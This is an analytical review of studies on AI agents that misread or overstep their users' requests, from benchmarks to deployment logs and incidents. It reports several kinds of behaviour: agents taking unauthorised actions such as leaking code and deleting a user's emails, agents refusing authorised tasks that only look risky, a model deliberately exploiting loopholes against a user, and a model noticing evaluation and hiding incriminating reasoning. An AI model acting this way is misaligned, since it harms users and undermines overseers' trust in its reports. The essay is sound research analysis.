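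Even a more capable model can't work out a detail that only the user knows without asking. On the 50 MCP-Atlas requests where earlier agents had always failed, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% without asking and 70% when it could ask. A better model might raise the 14% by finding clues that Opus 4.5 overlooked, like the column heading in the payroll task. It could not work out an arbitrary colour code without asking, and asking would help only if the user knew the code, as the simulated users in these experiments always did.

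Some apparent success at guessing may not carry over to real work either. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues withheld details from Qwen 3 Coder, it sometimes filled them in correctly from its own knowledge. The problems came from public software projects, so the model may have seen the solutions in training, which would not be the case with a company's private code.

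## Experiments on agents that do more than they were asked

A model that fills gaps in a request with what people usually want will sometimes add something the user did not want. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant why slide 2 is in landscape. Eighty are hinting that they want it changed, and 20 only want to know why. An assistant that takes every question literally explains the setting and misreads the 80. An assistant that is better at judging what people mean recognises the usual hint and changes the slide for everyone. It misreads only the other 20, but makes an edit they didn't ask for.

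Total misreadings have fallen from 80 to 20, but over-interpretations have risen from none to 20. These new mistakes may also be worse. Someone who wanted an edit but got an explanation can just ask for the edit, while someone who got an edit they didn't want may not notice it. And a bank clerk who is 95% sure that a customer would approve a transfer still has to ask, because predicting that someone would agree is different from having their permission.

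### A speaker whose silence means nothing

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can avoid making an inference that is usually right. Models played a building game in which a speaker might tell them to stack three blue blocks and then "stack two blocks" to the left of the tower. The second instruction gives no colour, and most people would use blue again.

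One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a colour or a number only when the usual inference gives the right answer. Literal Lisa leaves them out carelessly, and the inference is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt the model sees the structure the speaker had in mind, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the expected inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 92.4% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 88.8% of the time. With Lisa, GPT fell to 79% and Gemini to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%.

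Claude's steadiness doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn, because a builder who stops assuming blue still doesn't know the right colour. Blue is right one time in three with Lisa, so it may well be the best guess. Confidence is a better test of learning, because it should fall when Lisa leaves something out. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT's confidence in such cases was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was only 0.1 lower. All three models remained confident when either speaker gave complete instructions.

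In a second version, the models could ask one question per instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, and lost 10 for a wrong one and 5 for asking a question. Over 12 incomplete instructions, a builder who always makes the usual inference gains 120 points with Pia and loses 40 with Lisa. A builder who always asks and then builds correctly gains 60 with either. A builder would therefore score highest by learning to ask Lisa questions and to make the usual inference with Pia.

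None of the models did this. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. GPT had adjusted its confidence the most, but it asked Lisa no questions. People did somewhat better in an earlier study with the same instructions, even though nobody answered their questions. The half who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

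The experiment tested only one model from each of three companies, so it can't show whether results change as models grow more capable. Lisa also doesn't quite represent a person who means her words literally, since she does have a colour in mind. The model has to learn that her silence is not a hint. Similarly, it has to learn that when a user asks why a slide is in landscape and only wants to know, the question is not a hint to change the layout.

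### Goals that the person did not have

Asking questions doesn't always stop a model from adding things. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, in which a person had told a robot only some of their goals. The model also saw the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all of the person's goals. They report how often answers contained "added predicates", meaning at least one goal the person did not have.

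When the models answered without asking questions, Gemma 4 added goals in 17% of its answers and Qwen3.5 in 11%. When they asked questions first, those rates rose to 33% and 36%. The replies came from another language model playing the person, and they were sometimes false, which may explain part of the rise. But in the block-stacking puzzles, asking questions raised how often Gemma named exactly the right set of goals from 13% to 42%.

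These additions probably don't come from the mechanism in the slide example, because the researchers chose the goals at random, so knowledge of people would not have helped. A plan makes many things true along the way, and the models seem to have had trouble telling which the person cared about. The models only named the goals, and no robot acted on them.

Qwen, generally the strongest of the three models that completed both parts, added goals least often when it answered directly. Mistral Small, the weakest, added them in 82% of its direct answers to the block-stacking puzzles. This counts slightly against the idea that over-interpretation grows with ability, though three models of similar size are weak evidence of any trend.

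### Acting beyond the request

Agents can act on goals they add to a request. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench. Each task consists of a request, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the request does not authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent found the correct fix, but it also posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply. The researchers made sure that every task could be completed without unauthorised actions, so the agent did not need to post anything.

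One study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model ran at low and high reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

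Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate at which agents completed tasks did not correlate with how often they overstepped their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, but GLM overstepped much more often than GPT. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with the rate of overstepping at 19.3% for low effort and 19.1% for high effort. For individual combinations of model and harness, the change from low to high effort ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

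Zhang and colleagues recorded what agents did, not what they believed about the principal's wishes, so the 19.2% is not a rate of misreading. Some tasks contain a vague request or an ambiguous phrase, and an unauthorised action there is quite likely to be a misreading. Others offer a shortcut around a tedious but required procedure, and an agent that takes it may be disregarding the principal. A third kind includes so much material that the agent may lose track of a restriction.

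In 118 of the tasks, someone other than the principal has planted text to command or deceive the agent. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped less often with planted text (17.6%) than with a benign pressure (23.5%), such as a colleague without authority calling an extra step reasonable. Companies train their models to resist planted commands, and the models may not be as wary of a colleague who sounds sensible.

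A human reviewer and the language model that judged the runs disagreed about where the request ended in only 3 of 100 runs. In one, the principal asked an AI agent to send a list of show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The reviewer thought this went beyond the request, but the language model judged that it did not. Most people sending show dates to a booking agent would probably want the venue included, so an agent that predicts well what people want would tend to add such details.

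Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. Asking could plausibly have prevented some unauthorised actions, because a simulated principal refused anything on the forbidden list. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a question after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area, but this adjustment can't remove differences between individual tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted most often, in 45.6% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unauthorised actions.

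Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats asking as the cause. In practice, the person an agent asks may be unavailable, or may approve a request without reading it. A better experiment would make the same agent stop and ask in a randomly chosen half of its runs.

### Refusing what the principal allowed

An agent can avoid unauthorised actions by doing nothing, so tests should also measure how often it fails to complete authorised tasks. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of each task, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but leads to a forbidden action. GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action 99.5% of the time but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 99.9% and 40.4%.

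An agent that refuses authorised work can also be misreading its principal, by imagining a restriction that the principal never set. But it may also refuse because of its developer's safety rules, or fail because it lacks the skill. The forbidden versions were disguised requests for harmful work, so the high scores for avoiding them show that models are good at spotting harm, but not that they know how far an honest user's permission extends.

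Kimi K3 avoided forbidden actions just as often as GPT-5.5 but completed more of the risky-looking authorised tasks (58.7%). Larger models did not reliably do better. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the smaller V4 Flash on both measures, but Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, did worse on both than the newer Qwen3.8, with 27 billion.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both errors on the same 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives a request, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students chose from the same options, and the error rates are measured against their majority view. The table gives these rates in per cent for the nine models that were tested alongside another model from the same family, with the larger model in each family first.

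| Model | Acted where the students would not | Held back where the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2 | 29.0 |

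In the GPT-5.6 and Gemini families, the larger models acted more often where the students would have stopped, and held back less often where the students would have acted. This is the best evidence in these experiments for a link between capability and overstepping. But the larger GPT-OSS model made fewer errors of both kinds, and models from different companies differed more than models within any family.

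The students are also an unreliable standard. They were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, and the models were stricter than they were about unrequested actions. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action is the same calendar edit, but the user either asks the agent to move a meeting to 3 pm or only asks it to check the next day's calendar for clashes and report back. Across 12 such pairs, the share of students' votes for acting fell from 81% when the user had asked for the action to 53% when the user had not. The models' rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. These models nearly always decline an unrequested action when somebody shows it to them and asks whether to take it.

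Models may be less careful when they do the work themselves than when they judge a proposed action. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user in only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. It didn't necessarily overstep in the other attempts, because the tasks didn't show the proposed action and the model could have chosen a more modest one that needed no permission.

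### Misunderstanding on purpose

Some apparent misunderstandings require a good understanding of the request. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes a scenario in which a system prompt tells a model to keep as many gold rings as it can, but also to comply with the user's requests. The user then asks for "some gold rings". In 318 of 480 trials of this kind, with various objects, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object.

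When the model gave a user one ring, it was serving the system prompt's goal at the user's expense, not misreading the word "some". When Choi and colleagues asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly. In one trial, it wrote that "some" was ambiguous and chose the smallest quantity that would count as complying.

Stronger models exploited loopholes more often in some tests. Larger Qwen 2.5 models gave away fewer objects than smaller ones, though generally still more than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave away more than one, but in a card game with ambiguous scoring rules it exploited the ambiguity more than Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o. Models that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's R1 did not exploit the loopholes. A similar test about tax law is hard to interpret because many of the models predicted that the government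 would prefer people to pay less. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and each had an explicit reason to look for a loophole, which an assistant serving only its user does not have.

### Capability, training and instructions

Keeping the model the same while changing the software around it helps show what makes agents overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside several coding products. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and a file called .env.old, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

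Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an out-of-scope action 27.7% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and 1.1% of the time in OpenHands, which pauses to ask before continuing. A human reviewer agreed with only about three-quarters of a sample of violations flagged by automatic checks, but that many errors would be unlikely to explain the gap.

The harness made much less difference in AuthorizationBench, where average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across three harnesses. In all three, Zhang and colleagues let agents choose when to consult the principal. The products that Qu and colleagues compared differ in whether the agent has to stop at all, which probably matters more than the rest of the software.

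Instructions also affect how often agents overstep. In 76 Claude Code scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed a passage stating what the user had consented to, and the rate of overstepping rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller in the larger, more varied set, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Written rules worked even better in DelegationBench, where the three models Pochampally tested were 97% to 100% accurate when a policy determined the right decision. Their few mistakes were unnecessary questions.

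*SNARE (2026)*, another test of overeager coding agents, found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of its harmless tasks. That is close to AuthorizationBench's overall figure only by coincidence. *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour, and AuthorizationBench starts from known failures, so neither figure estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

Training can change an agent's behaviour without making it larger. Yang and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 alongside an "uncensored" version of it. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks that looked risky, up from 37.1%, but avoided only 66.4% of the forbidden actions, down from 97.4%. Yang and colleagues were able to improve both measures at once by training a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts. Completion of the authorised tasks rose by 18.2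 percentage points on average, and avoidance of forbidden actions rose by 5.4.

Developers' own tests of successive models show that more capable models can overstep less. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

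OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from how it chose data to how it graded the model's behaviour. It had also strengthened its alignment training after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Capability and training therefore changed together. An agent that leaves its permitted scope because a task is impossible may also know that it is doing so, in which case the test measures how often agents disregard their limits rather than how often they misunderstand them.

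The testing itself could partly explain the low rates. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. So when Astra oversteps, its reasoning may be less useful for telling whether it misread what people wanted or disregarded it.

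On this evidence, over-interpretation depends less on capability than on how companies train and instruct their models and whether the product makes an agent stop and ask. Understanding people better does make plausible additions easier to think of, and the bolder behavior of the GPT-5.6 and Gemini models may reflect this. But Astra overstepped less than Sol, and the same Sonnet model went from rarely overstepping to doing so in more than a quarter of runs when only the product changed. Nobody has yet varied capability while holding training and instructions fixed, so capability could still have a modest effect.

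## Records of people working with deployed agents

Experiments measure error rates on requests the experimenters chose, not on the work people give agents every day. Logs of real sessions cover that work, but nobody wrote down beforehand what each user wanted, so researchers have to infer it from how users reacted. Most of the evidence concerns software developers, because their tools keep detailed logs and some developers publish them.

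### Misreadings that developers complained about

Tang and colleagues, whose study supplied the pagination and slide examples, drew their 20,574 sessions from two sources. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents. They date from September 2024 to April 2026, and most took place in code editors such as Cursor. The other 5,785 are command-line sessions from early 2026. The developers had chosen to publish all of these logs.

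OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded breakdowns that led the developer to object or to correct the agent, and it had to support each record with quotations. Reading the whole session matters because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third.

This produced 29,896 records, and a second pass removed nearly half of them as unsound, leaving 16,118 episodes. In some of the removed records, GPT-5.4 had flagged behaviour that didn't seem to bother the developer. In others, it had flagged a skipped step that the agent might have carried out without leaving a trace in the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%. Annotators also read 30 sessions to see what the model had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. When Tang and colleagues repeated the process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus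 4.8, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, so the count doesn't depend much on which of the two models is used.

Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, or about 4,300. They broke an explicit instruction more often, in 38.33%. Tang and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, which is not a misreading.

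The researchers traced 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified instruction. In one such episode, the developer asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that the page already had infinite scroll pagination, so there was no need to navigate by hand. The agent kept its first interpretation of the instruction even though the developer's question should have cast doubt on it.

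A better agent might have found some of the missing details elsewhere, such as in numbered links on a site's other pages, so the 44.10% does not measure the error floor. The figure is also approximate, because GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' agreed labels only 72% of the time.

These results also give a rough rate of misreading per turn, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes of all kinds per turn, and 28.39% of those involved misread intent, or about 3.7 misreadings per 100 turns. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per turn, and 24.31% of those involved misread intent, or about 1.2 misreadings per 100 turns. The gap is smaller per session. The published percentages imply that about 65% of the episodes came from editor sessions, which gives roughly 24 misreadings per 100 editor sessions and 17 per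 100 command-line sessions.

### Why the rate fell

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, and so did the share of episodes involving misread intent. But when Tang and colleagues looked at editor sessions and command-line sessions separately, that share rose in both, although neither rise was statistically significant.

A change in the mix of sessions can produce this odd result. The episode counts in this table are invented, but the percentages are close to the real averages.

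| Episodes with misread intent | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Editor sessions | 252 of 900 (28%) | 87 of 300 (29%) |
| Command-line sessions | 23 of 100 (23%) | 168 of 700 (24%) |
| All sessions | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) |

Misread intent's share of problems rises by one point in each kind of session but falls by two points overall, because most of the later episodes come from the command line, where that share is lower. The overall fall, an example of Simpson's paradox, is therefore poor evidence that misreading became a smaller part of developers' troubles.

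Some researchers expect it to become a larger part. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that as agents get better at producing working code, communicating what the user wants becomes the main obstacle. The rises within each kind of session fit that view, but they are too uncertain to be strong evidence for it.

Misreadings can become rarer even while their share of episodes rises. If episodes of all kinds fell from 12 to 6 per 100 turns and the share with misread intent stayed at 27%, misreadings would fall from 3.2 to 1.6 per 100 turns. The share would have to double to 54% to keep them at 3.2. In the real data, the overall rate and the overall share both fell, so misreadings that drew a complaint must have become rarer per turn across the collection.

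A shift from editors to the command line could also explain some of the fall in episodes per turn, but by a rough estimate no more than about two-thirds of it. Command-line sessions have fewer episodes per turn, so the shift would lower the overall rate even if agents in both settings were as error-prone as ever. If every developer had switched between the start of February 2025 and the end of April 2026, the rate would have dropped from 0.132 to 0.051, a difference of 0.081. The straight line that Tang and colleagues fitted drops by 0.000264 episodes per turn each day, or about 0.12 over those 453 days.

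The actual switch was only partial. If the command line's share of all turns had risen from 10% to 80%, for example, that shift would account for a drop of 0.057, less than half of the observed drop.

This check assumes that a straight line describes the whole period and that the average rate for each kind of session would have stayed the same. It also assumes that the daily rates and the two averages were calculated comparably, since averaging over sessions gives a different result from averaging over turns. Tang and colleagues don't report how the rate changed within each kind of session, which would be a much better test.

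Episodes seem to cluster in particular projects. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository (a project's store of code) also had one in 52% of cases, compared with 34% after a session without any. An influx of easier projects or more skilled developers could therefore also lower the overall rate without any change in the agents.

### What else could lower the number of complaints

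I think better models probably explain part of the fall, but the logs can't show how much. Most logs don't name the model, and where the name is known, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses, which leaves too little variety for a comparison. These data don't allow the obvious test, which is to compare developers who used an older and a newer model for similar work in the same month.

The count also leaves out mistakes that developers fix without complaint. If developers did this more often, the rate would fall even though agents misread them just as often. Developers who delegate more of their work may also check less of it and so miss some misreadings.

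The people who publish their logs are mostly early adopters, and changes in this group may make the agents seem to have improved more than they have. People who found agents useless had little reason to keep using them, so the later logs may contain more satisfied users. Those who stayed had time to learn which requests go wrong and how to phrase them better. Agents would then misread them less often, but because the users had improved.

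Some changes could instead raise the error rate per turn. The growth in task length suggests that agents now do more between user messages, which gives them more chances to go wrong in each turn. If so, a falling rate per turn is stronger evidence of improvement.

### Interruptions, objections and surviving code

The command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues added came from a collection that has since grown. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection as of September 2026, when it held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages. Because the two studies share some data, their agreement on any point is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

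In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in 45.7%. The second rate is about nine times the 0.051 episodes per turn that Tang and colleagues found in their command-line sessions, most of which also used Claude Code.

The gap comes largely from what each study counts. Baumann and colleagues label every user message separately, so a developer who complains five times about the same mistake adds five objections. Tang and colleagues would usually record one episode. Baumann and colleagues' labels also cover bug reports and changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which are not misreadings. The small model that did the labelling agreed with human experts only 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. The 45.7% is a fair sign of how much steering agents need, but it is weak evidence of how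 often they misunderstand.

Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while newer models replaced older ones. If complaints closely tracked model quality, they should have fallen. Developers may have attempted harder work as the models improved, or come to expect more of them. This seems to conflict with the decline that Tang and colleagues found, though the two periods overlap by only four months and the studies count different things.

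In the first version of *SWE-chat*, which appeared in April 2026 with 6,000 sessions, 44.3% of agent-written code survived into the developers' commits (the saved versions of a project). By September, the share had risen to 59.4%.

This apparent progress coincided with changes in the collection. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

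These developers objected about as often when the agent wrote everything as when they shared the work, which counts against the idea that they had stopped paying attention.

Surviving code is an indirect sign of whether the agent understood the request. Developers delete code that does what they asked for but does it badly, and they keep code that rests on a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the collection doesn't include the session at all.

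### How often agents stop to ask

A system that asks more questions could misread people less often without being better at guessing what they want. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the largest set of figures on how often an agent asks, from 500,000 Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

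This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it needs help, though Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% were to get test results or other diagnostic information. As in AuthorizationBench, the agent chose when to consult the user, so the figures can't show how many mistakes its questions prevented.

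Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than developers interrupted it, and the researchers were surprised by how far this fell below Anthropic's figure. The users differ, since Anthropic sampled its whole customer base and SWE-chat contains open-source developers who volunteered their logs. The definition of a question probably matters too. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a tool that pauses the work and offers the user a set of options. A count based on that tool would miss questions that the agent asks in the ordinary text of a reply.

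Anthropic's data also show why interruptions are a poor measure of misreading. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were twice as likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they had more occasion to step in while it was running. Their higher rate does not necessarily mean they received worse work. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. A product's interruption rate could therefore fall because it attracted many beginners, even if its model stayed the same.

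The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they had to intervene in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better understanding of users could explain these changes, but so could better code or staff getting more practice with the tool. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgments of which tasks were hard and whether they succeeded.

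### The deleted inbox

Single incidents offer much more detail than these averages. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent OpenClaw had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked it to go through her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. It began deleting her emails without permission. Yue later called using it on her real inbox a "rookie mistake", because that inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked on the small "toy" one, according to Ahmed (2026) in Fortune's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

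Yue believes that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and that her instruction was lost as a result. If she is right, the agent did not misread the instruction, because it no longer had it.

Yue was not certain of the whole explanation. When somebody suggested that other instructions might have encouraged the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find, but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. If one remained, the agent could have misread it as permission to go ahead.

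Compaction is common enough for such losses to matter. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) covers 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, from one week in June 2026. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of them, and in 22.6% of those in which the model had more than 100,000 tokens to read. A typical compaction removed 72.8% of what the model had to read. Liu and colleagues did not collect the text of the conversations, so they could not measure how often compaction removed a user's instruction.

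An incident like Yue's shows that a failure can happen in ordinary use, even to an expert who has given an explicit rule. It can also suggest a mechanism for researchers to test, as Yue's did for the inbox experiment on compaction.

But one incident can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many people gave OpenClaw a similar instruction and had no trouble. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views partly because of her job, and the same failure might have gone unnoticed if it had happened to someone else.

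A growing number of reports wouldn't show that agents are getting worse, either. If ten times as many people use agents and each person is half as likely to have an accident, there are still five times as many accidents.

Accounts of even a famous case can differ on basic facts. The title of the AI Incident Database entry says that the agent reportedly "tried to delete" Yue's emails, while the OECD entry says that it deleted hundreds. A speaker at a technology conference, quoted by Ahmed, said that Yue had lost her entire inbox.

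## Longer and less familiar tasks

Coding agents draw fewer complaints per turn than they used to, but people also give them bigger jobs. A finished job is now less likely to contain a misreading only if errors per decision have fallen faster than the number of decisions left to the agent has grown.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *N* open decisions, and the system has a chance *q* of misreading the principal on each. It will make *N* × *q* misreadings on average. If the decisions are independent, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

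A manager might trust an old model to tidy a report, which involves 10 open decisions, and a new model to write the whole report, which involves 100.

| | Old model, small job | New model, large job |
|---|---|---|
| Open decisions | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of misreading each | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average misreadings per job | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 39% |

The new model is a quarter as likely to misread any given decision, but a finished job is now twice as likely to contain a misreading. An experimenter who gave both models the same requests would measure a fourfold improvement, even though the manager would see more jobs go wrong.

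If she hands over 1,000 large jobs instead of 1,000 small ones, the total number of misreadings rises from 200 to 500. But if the total amount of work stays the same, 100 large jobs replace the 1,000 small ones, and misreadings fall to 50.

If jobs involve ten times as many open decisions, *q* must fall about tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, to keep the chance of at least one misreading per job at 18%. Greater capability alone may not achieve that, because part of *q* comes from missing evidence. If missing evidence kept *q* from falling below 0.2%, a job with 1,000 open decisions would have an 86% chance of at least one misreading, however capable the model, unless it asked questions.

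### How fast tasks are lengthening

METR's time horizons are the usual evidence that AI systems can take on longer work. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which that model succeeds half the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. If the number of open decisions grew in proportion, *q* would have to fall tenfold every year just to keep the rate per task steady.

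Models haven't improved that fast on tests of how well they infer what people want. On JARVIS-Bench, the error rate fell by only about a third between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released about a year later. Many of the preferences it tests are hard to guess, though, and models may be improving faster on the decisions in ordinary work.

METR's growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate matters more here, because it determines how quickly *q* would have to fall.

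A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model's horizon can grow tenfold without the model getting much better at anything else, such as understanding people.

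The tasks people delegate may also be getting longer more slowly than METR's figures suggest. Few people would hand over a job that an AI fails half the time, and METR's time horizons are shorter at higher success rates. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

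Misreading could explain part of this gap, since a colleague's request leaves out more than a benchmark's instructions do. But real work also involves messier code and results that are harder to check. If the jobs people delegate only double in size each year, *q* only needs to halve each year.

### Does a longer task leave more decisions open?

METR's tasks can't show whether the number of open decisions grows in proportion to a task's length, because METR designed them to leave few decisions open. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are "self-contained and well-specified", and a computer can score the results. A task whose right answer depended on somebody's unstated wishes would be hard for a computer to score. A 27-hour METR task could therefore leave fewer decisions open than a one-line request to plan a birthday party.

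*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. Some runs are also long only because the agent keeps failing, which can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Counting steps would therefore greatly overstate the number of decisions a principal cares about.

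People may also explain long jobs more fully. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI describes these as "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. However, models tend to miss more requirements when a prompt lists many of them, so fuller instructions don't remove every problem.

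The open decisions in a job are often connected. Whether the manager's report is for engineers affects its length, its vocabulary and how much background it needs. Suppose the 100 decisions fall into ten groups of ten, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. With *q* still at 0.5%, the chance of at least one misreading falls from 39% to 5%. The average stays at 0.5 misreadings per job, because each misread group adds ten. The manager gets a report with misreadings less often, but some of the reports that have them may be useless to her.

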